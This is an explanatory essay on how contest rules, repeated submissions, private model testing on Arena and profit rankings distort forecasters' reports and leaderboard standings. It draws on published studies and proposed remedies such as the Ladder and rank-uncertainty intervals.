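When more than three forecasters all believe an event is 70% likely, it is not stable for all of them to report 100%. If four of them do, each has a 25% chance of the prize, but any one of them could raise that to 30% by reporting a lower number and winning alone if the event doesn't happen. With ten forecasters, there is a stable outcome in which seven report 100% and three report 0%, so three claim to be certain of an outcome they consider unlikely. Each of the ten has a 10% chance of winning, and nobody can do better by changing only her own report.

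People who enter basketball pools sometimes pick a less likely winner to improve their chance of finishing first. A reader of the blog post *To Gamble or Not To Gamble, That is the Question* (2016) described picking Arizona to beat Kentucky in a final, although his forecast favoured Kentucky. He expected to win the contest if Arizona won, whereas a correct pick of Kentucky could still have left him behind someone who made the same pick and did better in the earlier rounds.

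The average report of the ten forecasters is 70%, which is what they all believe, so such contests may still produce a good combined forecast. Lichtendahl and other colleagues made a version of this defence in 2013. They showed that, in a common model of shared and private information, a simple average of gamed forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better ways of combining forecasts consistently beat simple averaging and can use honest reports. An accurate average also doesn't help an organiser identify which individuals forecast well.

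### Do many questions restore honesty?

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) show in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that a long contest does not, in general, make honesty the best strategy, even though luck matters less over many questions. They call the belief that it does folklore, and as an example they quote Aldous (2019), who wrote in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* that "in the long run it is best to be 'honest'". But Aldous was describing how to get the best expected score, and he says later in the same paper that someone whose only aim is to win should not report truthfully.

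The counterexample concerns a forecaster who is far ahead. MacKay was once in that position, leading his mathematics department's prediction tournament for the 2010 football World Cup with a few games to go. His head of department was second. To protect his lead, MacKay submitted much more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. He then noticed that they almost matched the bookmakers' odds, and it turned out that the head had been basing forecasts on those odds all along. The gap between a leader and her nearest rival cannot change when they submit the same forecasts.

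Monroe and colleagues call this hedging, and they show that a forecaster may want to hedge even before the contest starts. In their example, an expert knows the true probability of every event, and each event is equally far from a coin toss. Her rivals know nothing and believe 50% every time. If the rivals report honestly, each has an average Brier score of exactly 0.25. Suppose the expert reports r for the likelier outcome of each event, and a share s of those outcomes happen. She beats her rivals when

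s(1 − r)² + (1 − s)r² < 1/4

For any r above 50%, this simplifies to s > (r + ½)/2, so her share of successes must exceed the midpoint between her report and 50%. A more cautious report lowers the share she needs. The table applies this to 100 questions where the more likely outcome has a 60% chance.

| Expert's report | Likelier outcomes needed, out of 100 | Chance of winning | Expected Brier score |
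|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 66 | 13% | 0.280 |
| 60% (honest) | 56 | 82% | 0.240 |
| 55% | 53 | 94% | 0.243 |
| 51% | 51 | 97% | 0.248 |

The honest report has the best expected score, but a report of 51% wins more often. Its score hardly varies, though it gives up most of the expert's expected lead. With more questions, a lower report still improves the expert's chance of winning, because it always reduces the share of questions the expert must get right. The improvement is smaller, since with 1,000 questions the honest expert would already win about 99.9% of the time.

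Rivals might not report 50% if they expected the expert to hedge, so the formal result goes further than this calculation. It shows that if everyone is roughly honest, the expert can do better by moving her reports halfway towards 50%, so a roughly honest contest is never an equilibrium (a situation in which nobody gains by changing strategy). In one example, the expert is 90% sure of each of 32 or more events, and reporting 70% for all of them beats any strategy close to her beliefs. With 32 events and honest rivals, reporting 70% lowers the number of successes she needs from 23 to 20. But she would get fewer than 23 less than once in 1,000 contests, so a forecaster that far ahead has very little to gain by hedging.

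Monroe and colleagues also prove that two contestants will report almost honestly if each is unsure what the other will report, their scores vary enough by chance, and each puts her own chance of winning at very roughly 20% to 80%. A single question then changes a contestant's chance of winning by an amount almost proportional to her score on it, and when a reward is proportional to a proper score, honest reporting is the best strategy. The largest misreport worth making shrinks with the fourth root of the number of questions, so making the contest 16 times as long would halve it.

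Longer contests can also violate those conditions. If one contestant is slightly better than the other, her lead grows with the number of questions until her rival has no realistic chance of winning. The result therefore applies best to contests of moderate length between people of similar ability.

Most contests have more than two serious contenders, and each has to beat the best score among the others. Monroe and colleagues conjecture that this gives a leading group of good forecasters a reason to exaggerate, even when they are equally skilled. It is less clear whether weak forecasters also gain from exaggerating in very long contests. In the version published in 2025, Monroe and colleagues report that they had not found an exaggerating strategy that worked for weak forecasters in numerical experiments.

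### How often does the best forecaster win?

An organiser might accept distorted forecasts if the prize still went to the best forecaster. Monroe and colleagues conjecture that the best forecaster would still win, given enough questions. But Aldous's simulations suggest that 100 questions can be too few, even when nobody tries to game the contest.

In the simplest example, 100 events each have a 50% chance of happening, and lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster reports 50% every time and gets a total score of exactly 25. A worse forecaster, who reports 40% or 60% at random, scores 26 on average but beats the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time. Against ten such rivals, the perfect forecaster would come first less than a quarter of the time.

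Aldous then simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions of varying difficulty. The contestants' typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to rank around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate contestants never won. The most accurate contestants all gave nearly the same forecasts and so got nearly the same score, while a few of the many less accurate contestants happened to err in the right direction on most questions. When even the best contestants had errors of 10 or 15 points, accuracy improved the chance of winning, but less than one might expect.

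The simulation assumes that contestants err independently of one another. Real forecasters read the same news and often make the same mistakes, so fewer of them can get lucky in different directions. Aldous acknowledges this and describes his model as over-simplified. The model still shows why a contestant might add errors on purpose, since an accurate forecast that many others share has little chance of coming first.

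### March Machine Learning Mania

Kaggle's March Machine Learning Mania, an annual contest to predict the US college basketball tournament known as March Madness, shows how entrants respond to these incentives. It began in 2014 with the men's tournament. Before the first game, entrants gave a probability for each of the 2,278 possible pairings of the 68 teams. They were scored on the 63 games after the preliminary round. Each entrant could submit two sets of forecasts, and only the better one counted. Prizes went to the top few places, and in 2016 they ranged from $10,000 for first to $1,000 for fifth.

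Kaggle originally ranked entries by their average log loss. The slides *Predicting the NCAA Basketball Tournament for Fun and Profit* (Arfa and Femiano, 2015) give the example of a 75% forecast, which receives a penalty of 0.29 if the team wins and 1.39 if it loses. An entrant who believes a favourite has a 70% chance but reports 99.9% improves her average over the 63 games by 0.006 if the favourite wins and worsens it by 0.09 if it loses. In 2015, the winning team scored 0.439 and the median team 0.489, so one failed gamble of this kind would have worsened an entrant's average by nearly twice the gap between them.

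Some entrants gambled anyway. Arfa and Femiano, who finished 79th of 341 teams that year, advised others to "gamble more" by adjusting their predictions for a few games by hand. They said that most of the top teams and most of the bottom teams had done this. Gambling makes both very good and very bad results more common, so it would seem to improve forecasts if one looked only at the winners.

*To Gamble or Not To Gamble, That is the Question* uses the example of an entrant who could see the standings and change her forecast just before the final game. With a big lead, she might leave her forecast alone or make it more cautious. Otherwise, she would probably want to gamble. She is much more likely to be behind than far ahead at that point, so according to the post, she should plan to gamble on at least the last game.

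One of its examples is Juho Kokkala, who in 2015 took a published set of forecasts called "Steal This Entry" and raised Kentucky's chances to 100%. The unaltered forecasts finished 42nd. Kentucky did not win the tournament, but if it had, Kokkala would probably have finished in the top two and won money.

In March 2016, another entrant simulated 700 tournaments with 900 virtual competitors who all knew the true odds, in *To Gamble or Not to Gamble in Kaggle's March Madness Competition*. In one version, the competitors added different amounts of random noise to the odds. Those who added the least had the best average rank, but the 88 most accurate never won any money. This matches Aldous's result and rests on the same assumption of independent errors.

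In another version, the competitors exaggerated by different amounts, and the honest one won the most money. The five who exaggerated least took almost all of the money. They were unusual in a field of exaggerators, like the three forecasters who reported 0% in the earlier example. When competitors also differed in accuracy, exaggeration seemed to help some of the less accurate ones, though the entrant thought he needed more simulations to be sure. The best strategy therefore depends on what everyone else submits, since exaggerating may not set a competitor apart when many others do it too.

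### How much luck decided the 2014 contest

The forecasters who won the first contest combined betting-market point spreads with statistics on how efficiently each team scored and defended. They later obtained all 433 entries from the organiser and simulated the tournament 10,000 times under several assumptions about the true odds. The table shows how their winning entry did in these simulations.

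| Assumed true odds | Finished first | Finished in the top ten | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winning entry's own forecasts | 11.7% | 44% | 14 |
| The team's other entry | 2.2% | 21% | 53 |
| Median of the top ten entries | 1.9% | 12% | 92 |
| Median of all entries | 0.6% | 5% | 146 |
| 50% for every game | 0% | less than 0.01% | 226 |

If the winner had been drawn at random, each entry would have had a 0.23% chance. If the team had known the exact odds of every game, its entry would have been about 50 times as likely to win, but it would still have lost nearly nine times in ten. Under the more modest assumptions in the third and fourth rows, its chance of winning was three to eight times that of a random entry. So the team's skill helped a great deal, but a single win is weak evidence of how good the forecasts were.

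Later contests provide similar evidence. *Using Experts' Opinions in Machine Learning Tasks* (2020) calculates that the model that won in 2019 would have come 349th of 934 in 2018 and 88th of 441 in 2017, which is above average but far from winning a prize. The paper suggests that many, if not all, of the contest's winning models were overfitted or lucky.

### How Andrew Landgraf won in 2017

Andrew Landgraf, a statistician at the research organisation Battelle, explicitly chose his entries to maximise his chance of a prize. He built one model of the games and another of what his competitors were likely to submit, which he trained on entries from 2015. He then simulated the tournament and the rival entries 10,000 times. A general-purpose optimiser was slow and gave poor results, so he drew many pairs of possible entries from the range of odds that were plausible under his first model. He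 submitted the pair that most often finished in the top five across the simulations.

The winner of one college basketball forecasting contest estimated that submitting his best forecast of each game would have given him a 15% chance of finishing in the top five, while the optimised pair of forecasts he submitted gave him a 25% chance. He finished ahead of more than 440 competitors, according to Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*.

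Having two entries may explain part of the increase, because the 25% refers to the pair and the 15% apparently to a single forecast. Both numbers also depend on his model of the competition, which predicted the fifth-place score well but underestimated the number of low-loss entries in 2017. His win is weak evidence for the estimate, since someone with a 15% chance of a top-five finish will sometimes win too. He told Battelle that luck plays a big role and that the goal is to maximise it. For 2018, when only the top three places earned prizes, he put his chance of winning one at about 4%.

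Monroe and colleagues cite Landgraf's interview with Kaggle as evidence that winners report more extreme probabilities. But Landgraf looked for entries that would do well against the likely field, and such an entry could be more extreme than his beliefs on some games and less extreme on others. The interview is still clear evidence of gaming, because he deliberately chose something other than his best forecasts.

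Landgraf also had to submit everything before the tournament began. MacKay recommends advance submission to keep players honest, and it does stop a leader from turning cautious near the end. But someone who had used earlier data to predict his rivals' entries could still exploit those predictions. Preventing this requires changing how the contest awards its prize, for example by using a lottery weighted by score.

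### The move to the Brier score

The contest used log loss when Google Cloud and the college sports association first sponsored it together, with $100,000 in prizes, according to Google's *One Shining AI Moment*. Kaggle adopted the Brier score in 2023, according to *The Competition*, a class handout built around that year's contest. The 2024 contest asked for predicted winners instead of probabilities, and the Brier score returned in 2025.

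The table shows the effect of the change for one game in which the entrant believes the favourite has a 70% chance. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Report | Log loss if favourite wins | Log loss if it loses | Expected log loss | Brier score if favourite wins | Brier score if it loses | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
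| 99.9% | 0.00 | 6.91 | 2.07 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0 | infinite | infinite | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Under log loss, a single wrong forecast of 100% receives an infinite penalty unless the organiser caps it. Under the Brier score, the same mistake adds only 0.51 more to the penalty for that game than an honest forecast of 70% would have. The 2026 contest averaged scores over 63 men's and 63 women's games, so the mistake would have worsened an entrant's final score by only 0.004. An entry that finished 21st with a score of 0.120 would have scored 0.124 instead.

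The reward for a successful gamble is also small, at 0.0007 in the final score, but the risk has fallen relative to the gain. Raising a 70% forecast to 99.9% under log loss risks about 16 times as much as it can gain, while raising it to 100% under the new rule, the Brier score, risks less than 6 times as much. Honest forecasts give the best expected score under either rule, but the lower relative risk under the Brier score should lead entrants who want a prize to gamble more.

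The evidence on whether they did is anecdotal. *The Competition* gives students who want to gamble code that predicts a certain win for South Florida over Marquette, or for Kansas in every game. Its warnings are about coding mistakes. An entrant's project page, *NCAA Basketball March Mania 2023*, describes changing some predictions by hand to "polarize" them and get a better log loss, although the contest used the Brier score that year. That looks more like a habit from earlier contests, or a misunderstanding, than a response to the new rule.

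In *Fail Better, Then Finish 21st* (2026), the entrant who came 21st out of 3,485 entries that year argues for leaving a model's predictions alone. He recalls wanting to lower a favourite's 93% chance to allow for an upset, then working out that any such adjustment worsens the Brier score on average. This is true if the model's probabilities are right, but it concerns the expected score, not the chance of winning a prize. The field was eight times the size of the one in 2014, so an honest forecaster had many more potentially lucky rivals to beat.

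A better test would compare the share of forecasts at or near 0% and 100% in the 2022 and 2023 entries. The comparison would have to cover the same kinds of games, because the women's tournament has more one-sided matches, for which an honest forecaster would also report probabilities near 0% or 100%.

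## How do repeated submissions and private trials inflate a ranking?

Participants who can enter many times and keep their best result can benefit from luck without gambling on any single outcome. Chance raises or lowers each measured score, and the highest of several scores has usually been raised. A leaderboard that shows only the best score therefore tends to overstate the entry's quality, even if every entry was an honest attempt. Participants can inflate their scores further by using each result to design the next entry.

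### The best of ten equal entries

Suppose a developer tests ten models on 500 questions each, and every model would answer 70% correctly in the long run. The standard error, or typical chance error, of each score is about 2 percentage points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors too high, or about 73%.

| Entries tried | Average excess of the best, in standard errors | Average score of the best |
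|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 71.2% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 73.2% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 74.1% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 74.6% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 76.6% |

Going from 10 entries to 1,000 only about doubles the inflation in the best score. A longer test reduces this inflation, but halving it takes four times as many questions.

Versions of the same model tend to get the same questions wrong, so their errors are correlated. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the excess shrinks to √(1 − ρ) times the figure in the table. But ρ is hard to know. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) trained five versions of a small Qwen model and tested them on GSM8K and MMLU. Question by question, the correlation between the versions' results was 0.90, which would cut the excess by two-thirds. But the ranking score gave the two benchmarks equal weight,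 and GSM8K has only 1,319 questions to MMLU's 14,042, so GSM8K caused 91% of the chance variation in the average. The versions agreed much less on GSM8K, so the correlation between their final scores was only 0.46, which cuts the excess by about a quarter. That correlation rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated MMLU's 57 subjects, instead of its individual questions, as the random sample.

Picking the top score can also bring a real improvement, because some versions are better than others. If the versions' true quality varies as much as the chance error does, the top scorer of ten will on average score 2.2 standard errors above the average version, and half of that lead will be real. On a fresh test, only the real half of the lead would be expected to remain.

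### Probing Kaggle's public leaderboard

Kaggle gives competitors test cases without the correct labels, then scores the answers they submit. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how Kaggle splits the hidden labels into two parts. The public leaderboard shows scores on one part throughout the contest, while the private leaderboard uses the other to decide the final ranking. Kaggle also limits how often people can submit and rounds the scores, though when the paper was written it rounded only to five decimal places.

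Blum and Hardt show how someone could exploit the public scores without knowing anything about the task. An attacker submits many sets of random yes-or-no labels and keeps those that score above 50%. The attacker then submits the most common label among the kept sets for each test case. Each kept set matches the public labels slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 public labels and 500 random entries, the best single entry would score about 52.4% and the majority vote about 58%. Both would still be right only half the time on the private labels.

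As the number of entries grows, inflation from the majority vote increases with the square root of that number, while inflation from picking the best entry increases only with the square root of its logarithm.

### Reading the answers from log loss

A more informative metric makes probing easier. From an accuracy score, an attacker learns only how many answers were right, but log loss also depends on which probabilities went with which outcomes. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, used this to recover hidden labels exactly. For example, if an attacker submits a 90% chance of Yes for one yes-or-no label and 99% for another, each possible pair of labels produces a different log loss, so the score reveals both.

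| First label | Second label | Total log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.12 |
| No | Yes | 2.31 |
| Yes | No | 4.71 |
| No | No | 6.91 |

The attacker can therefore work out both labels from a single reported score. For all the other cases, the attacker submits equal probabilities for every answer, so those cases add a known amount to the total that the attacker can subtract.

In a 2017 Kaggle contest on cervical cancer screening, Whitehill inferred the test labels from leaderboard scores without training a model. In the first stage, the leaderboard reported log loss on all 512 test images, each in one of three categories, and allowed five submissions a day. He worked out up to six labels per submission and had all 512 after 98 rounds. His log loss of 0.00000 put him fourth of 848 contestants.

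Whitehill fell to 225th in the final results, which used a larger test set. A quarter of that set was the original 512 images, for which his entry had perfect answers. The entry gave each category a one-in-three chance on the rest and still beat nearly three-quarters of the field. Whitehill recommends ranking people only on data for which the leaderboard has never reported a score.

### How the Ladder limits feedback

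Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, hides small changes in a team's score. In the basic version, the organiser chooses a step size, such as 1 percentage point, and the leaderboard does the following with each submission:

1. Calculate its error rate on the public labels.
2. Compare this with the best error rate the leaderboard has shown the team so far.
3. If the new rate is lower by more than one step, show it, rounded to the nearest step.
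4. Otherwise, show the previous best again.

Suppose a team whose best displayed error rate is 20% submits entries with error rates of 19.6%, 23% and 18.7%. The leaderboard will show 20%, 20% and 19%. The team can't tell that its first entry was slightly better than its previous best and its second was much worse. Hiding these differences blocks most of the majority-vote attack, which has to separate slightly good random entries from slightly bad ones. With a 1-point step, the displayed score can improve only about 100 times, which limits how much a team can learn from any number of submissions.

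Blum and Hardt prove that the displayed error rate will very probably stay close to the true error rate of the team's best entry. With n labels and k submissions, the gap is at most a constant times

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

For 4,000 labels and 1,000 submissions, this expression is about 0.16, or 16 percentage points before multiplying by the constant, so the guarantee is too loose to separate close competitors. The paper also proves that no leaderboard can guarantee a gap smaller than a constant times √(log(k)/n), even if the team chooses all its entries in advance. Best-of-N luck grows at the same rate, so limiting feedback can prevent probing but can't make up for a small test set.

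The Ladder did much better in experiments than its guarantee requires. Blum and Hardt used a version that sets its own step, showing a new score only if it beats the old one by more than the standard error of their difference. When they simulated the majority-vote attack with 4,000 public labels, the ordinary leaderboard soon showed badly inflated scores, while the Ladder's were only slightly inflated.

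Someone with many accounts can get around the limit because each account receives its own feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### How much do Kaggle competitors overfit?

These attacks show what a determined cheat can do. Ordinary competitors may also overfit the public leaderboard by keeping changes that helped only by chance, but they seem to do so much less than the theory allows.

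Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to recalculate the rankings in a Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, and the order was very close to Kaggle's. The Ladder had little overfitting to prevent, since the top entries did slightly better on the private data than on the public data. The top ranks were still uncertain. Of the nine entries just below the top public entry, only those in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from it on the private data.

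A much larger 2019 study of many Kaggle competitions by Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial overfitting despite repeated use of the public test sets, according to *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025).

Blum and Hardt suggest one reason overfitting is rare: competitors who change course only when a new entry scores well above their previous best are, in effect, applying the Ladder to themselves. Leading entries also tend to make the same mistakes, so trying many of them is less likely to produce a lucky score. This is good evidence that honest competitors rarely overfit a large test set, but it is less reassuring for AI benchmarks that have no private data to decide the final ranking.

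### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength π and assumes that

P(model i beats model j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A model with three times its opponent's strength should win 75% of their battles. Arena finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely, so it can use shared opponents to compare two models that never faced each other. It reports the strengths on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of battles, and an 11-point lead to 51.6%. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6.3 points.

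### Meta's 27 private models

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Arena using data on 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some providers tested many unreleased versions of a model under code names, saw the results privately and published only the version they preferred. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and they disclosed that Cohere's experience there had prompted the study.

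*The Leaderboard Illusion* attributed the anonymous models to companies by asking each model who had trained it. By this count, which may contain some mistakes, Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March. The paper's conference abstract says the provider with 27 versions then released one model publicly, which ranked second.

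Singh and colleagues simulated a provider whose versions had an average rating of 1200. Testing 20 versions and keeping the best raised the expected rating by about 50 points. A summary box in the same paper gives a different figure, about 100 points from 10 versions. In another simulation, a provider whose models were weaker on average overtook a stronger rival that had entered only one model.

They also ran two tests on Arena itself. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. A provider that published only the better of two such copies would gain about 6 points on average. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between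 them. That gap probably includes a real difference in quality.

Private trials can also guide the next version, as repeated submissions do on Kaggle, because providers receive the prompts that Arena's users wrote. Singh and colleagues collected 5.9% of prompts when they tested one version and 19.4% when they tested three. About 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

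To measure the effect of training on Arena data, researchers trained one model without any and another on a mix that was 70% Arena data. The win rate against one of Meta's models rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from Arena's users. The gain did not carry over to general knowledge, since scores on MMLU fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%.

### What Arena's reply answers

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this gain fades to zero as fresh votes arrive. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation in that figure mixed luck with real differences between versions. LMArena considers helping a developer find its best model part of a benchmark's job.

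Their estimate is credible as the effect of luck alone. The top-scoring of 50 equally good models would be rated 2.25 standard errors too high, which is about 14 points after 3,000 votes. But a gain of 50 points from 20 versions implies that the versions' measured ratings vary by about 27 points. With 3,000 votes each, chance would explain only about 6% of that variance, so almost all of the simulated gain would come from versions that Arena's voters actually preferred.

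The 11-point gain depends on the number of votes. Gains from luck are inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so the same 50 tests would yield about 19 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum in Arena's current policy. If Arena pools 3,000 votes from private testing with 2,000 new ones, about 7 of the 11 points will remain. If it counts only the new votes, the bias disappears at once, but the rating is less precise until more votes arrive.

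New votes can't remove an advantage that comes from tailoring a model to Arena's voters, because the voters will keep preferring it. Meta's Llama 4 entry is an example. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the publicly available version separately. Luck may have played little part in the choice of the customised model, but its rating was still a poor guide to the model that people could download.

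The operators' reply on equal treatment is only partly convincing. They said they had published rules in March 2024 for testing unreleased models, that any provider could use them, and that Cohere had tested nine such models in 2025. But they also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that providers may test several versions, which suggests that the existing one did not. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* now contains that permission, presumably added after the promise.

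The operators were right that ArenaHard is separate from Arena and uses a language model as its judge. The training experiment therefore shows that Arena data helps on similar prompts, but not how many Arena rating points it adds. The operators did not dispute that Meta had tested 27 versions, and they confirmed that Arena publishes results only for publicly available models.

### Arena's present rules

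Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score and to limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. As of October 2026, Arena's rules required neither. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, providers may test several versions if the system has capacity. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on each version unless the provider withdraws it earlier. It shares the results privately.

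Arena has improved how it labels the scores of privately tested models. In its reply, it promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if more than 10 models had been in private testing at once. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records a broader rule from 18 September 2025, under which Arena marks the score of any model it first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until there are enough fresh votes, though the policy doesn't specify how many.

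Arena has also addressed the confusion over Llama 4. A provider that launches a model on the site before its general release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Discarding old votes is also feasible. According to the changelog, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards in July 2026, using only votes from 1 July onwards.

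### Showing how uncertain a rank is

Even without private testing, a leaderboard compares many noisy scores, so the top-ranked model may not be the best. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, a 2026 conference paper, resampled the prompts in benchmark data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The reported winner was the best model only 0% to 58% of the time.

They propose publishing a list of plausible winners instead of a single one. Their method repeatedly resamples the questions, keeping all the models' results on each question together, to estimate how far the best model might trail the leader by chance. Every model within that distance of the leader goes on the list. These lists included the best model at least 95% of the time, but they contained 8 to 35 models. A list of 35 is little help to someone choosing a model, though it does show that the benchmark can't identify a winner. Choosing a false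 winner may also do little harm, since it can be almost as good as the true one.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) correct the scores as well as the ranks in *SOTA or Luck?*. They applied their method to 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of SWE-bench. In each of 5,000 rounds, they drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and ranked the models again. They then measured how far the new leader's score on the sample exceeded its score on all 500 tasks. The average excess, scaled down to the noise level of the full benchmark, estimates how much luck contributes to the top score.

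The correction lowered the two tied leaders' scores from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than this 0.9-point correction.

Xu and colleagues used the same samples to give each model a range of plausible ranks. Both leaders could plausibly rank anywhere from first to sixth, and 13 models belonged to the top tier. To check the score correction, they selected leaders on half of the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 percentage points.

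If someone checks a 95% range every day on a leaderboard that updates continuously, the chance that the range will be wrong at least once is more than 5%. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) offers ranges that remain valid however often people check them.

The correction by Xu and colleagues accounts for luck among the models on a leaderboard, but not among versions that a provider tested and never listed. Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many hidden versions a provider could have tested before its published lead would no longer be statistically significant. They examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different providers on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be significant even assuming no private testing. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, well below the 1.64 required for significance.

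Hidden versions matter for the few leads that pass this test. On the first version of the leaderboard, the top model led by 2.61 standard errors. If its developer had chosen it from 27 independent versions, the lead would have needed to be about 2.9 standard errors to be significant. A lead of 2.61 would still be significant if every pair of versions had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other estimates. Yang and Chen measured correlations as low as 0.42 in some model families. The figure of 27 is borrowed from Meta's tests on Arena, and nobody outside the company that submitted the top model knows how many versions it tried or how similar they were.

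Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask providers to declare how many candidates they tried and to supply a record showing that they fixed the list of candidates before seeing any benchmark results. A declared number is hard to verify. Testing the chosen model again on new questions avoids the problem, because luck from the earlier trials doesn't carry over to the new score.

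## Does the most profitable forecaster have the best forecasts?

Prediction markets rank traders by profit, but the most profitable trader may not have the most accurate forecasts. Profit also depends on the price, the size of each bet and how many contracts others will sell at that price. Profit still looks harder to inflate than a benchmark score, because a trader earns nothing by repeating the current price or by answering an easy question whose answer the price already reflects.

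### How a forecast becomes a bet

A binary contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Write m for its market price in dollars and y for the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Each contract gains y − m. A bet of s dollars buys s/m contracts, so its profit is

s × (y/m − 1)

A dollar spent on contracts at 50 cents returns $2 if the event happens, and at 20 cents it returns $5. A trader who thinks the event is less likely than the price implies can buy a "No" contract, which costs about 1 − m and pays $1 if the event does not happen.

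*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduces Prophet Arena, a benchmark that collects language models' probabilities for events listed on Kalshi, a US prediction market, and simulates bets on those events. It bets $1 in every market, on Yes if the model's probability is above the market price and on No if it is below.

Yang and colleagues use an example to show that ranking forecasters by profit can reward the worse forecast. An event has a true probability of 60%, and the contract costs 50 cents. One model forecasts 45% and the other 90%. The first has the better expected Brier score, 0.2625 against 0.33 (lower is better). But it buys No and loses 10 cents per contract on average, while the second buys Yes and gains 10 cents.

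The market price, read as a forecast of 50%, has an expected Brier score of 0.25, so the second model makes money with a worse forecast than the market's. Its forecast only had to be on the correct side of the price, and 51% would have produced the same bet. With a fixed stake, profit doesn't depend on how far the forecast is from the market price, much as accuracy doesn't depend on how far it is from 50%.

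### Why exaggeration can pay

Traders usually bet more when they disagree more with the price. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, worked out how accuracy and stakes combine in that case. Let r be the forecast and p the true probability. The stake they derive from the Brier score is 2(r − m) contracts, where a negative number means buying No. If the trader can buy them all at the price m, her expected profit is

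2(r − m)(p − m) = [(m − p)² − (r − p)²] + (r − m)²

The part in square brackets is the score gap, or how much better her expected Brier score is than the market's. The last term is the squared distance between her forecast and the price. The table applies the formula to the same event and adds a third forecaster, who reports the true probability, 60%.

| Forecast | Contracts bought | Score gap | Squared distance from price | Expected profit |
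|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.1 No | −0.0125 | 0.0025 | −$0.01 |
| 60% | 0.2 Yes | 0.01 | 0.01 | $0.02 |
| 90% | 0.8 Yes | −0.08 | 0.16 | $0.08 |

The 90% forecaster earns four times as much as the honest one only because she buys four times as many contracts. She spends 40 cents and the honest forecaster spends 10, and both make 20% on their money. Reporting 100% would raise her profit to $0.10. Expected profit rises linearly with the reported probability, so the most profitable report is an extreme one, as in Metaculus's die example.

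Ranking by percentage return would tie these two. But like ranking by average score, it would discourage a trader who has one excellent bet from adding others that are merely good.

### What happens when buying moves the price

In a real market, a large purchase uses up the cheapest offers and pushes the price up. Gu and colleagues call the extra cost liquidity loss, and the full formula becomes

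expected profit = score gap + distance from price − liquidity loss

Some prediction markets use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and raises its price by a fixed formula as people buy. If that formula comes from the Brier score, a trader who pushes the price from m to r pays every price in between. Her profit is

2 ∫ₘʳ (y − t) dt = (m − y)² − (r − y)²

This equals the amount by which her Brier score improves on the market's. The liquidity loss exactly cancels the distance term, so the honest forecaster who reports 60% expects to gain 0.01, while the forecaster who reports 90% expects to lose 0.08. Gu and colleagues prove the same result for automated market makers built on other proper scoring rules.

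Kalshi and Polymarket instead use order books, which match traders' offers to buy with other traders' offers to sell. Polymarket switched from an automated market maker after its launch. In an order book, the cost of exaggerating depends on how many offers are waiting. A small bet in a busy market hardly moves the price, so liquidity loss does little to discourage exaggeration there.

### Which stakes turn accuracy into profit?

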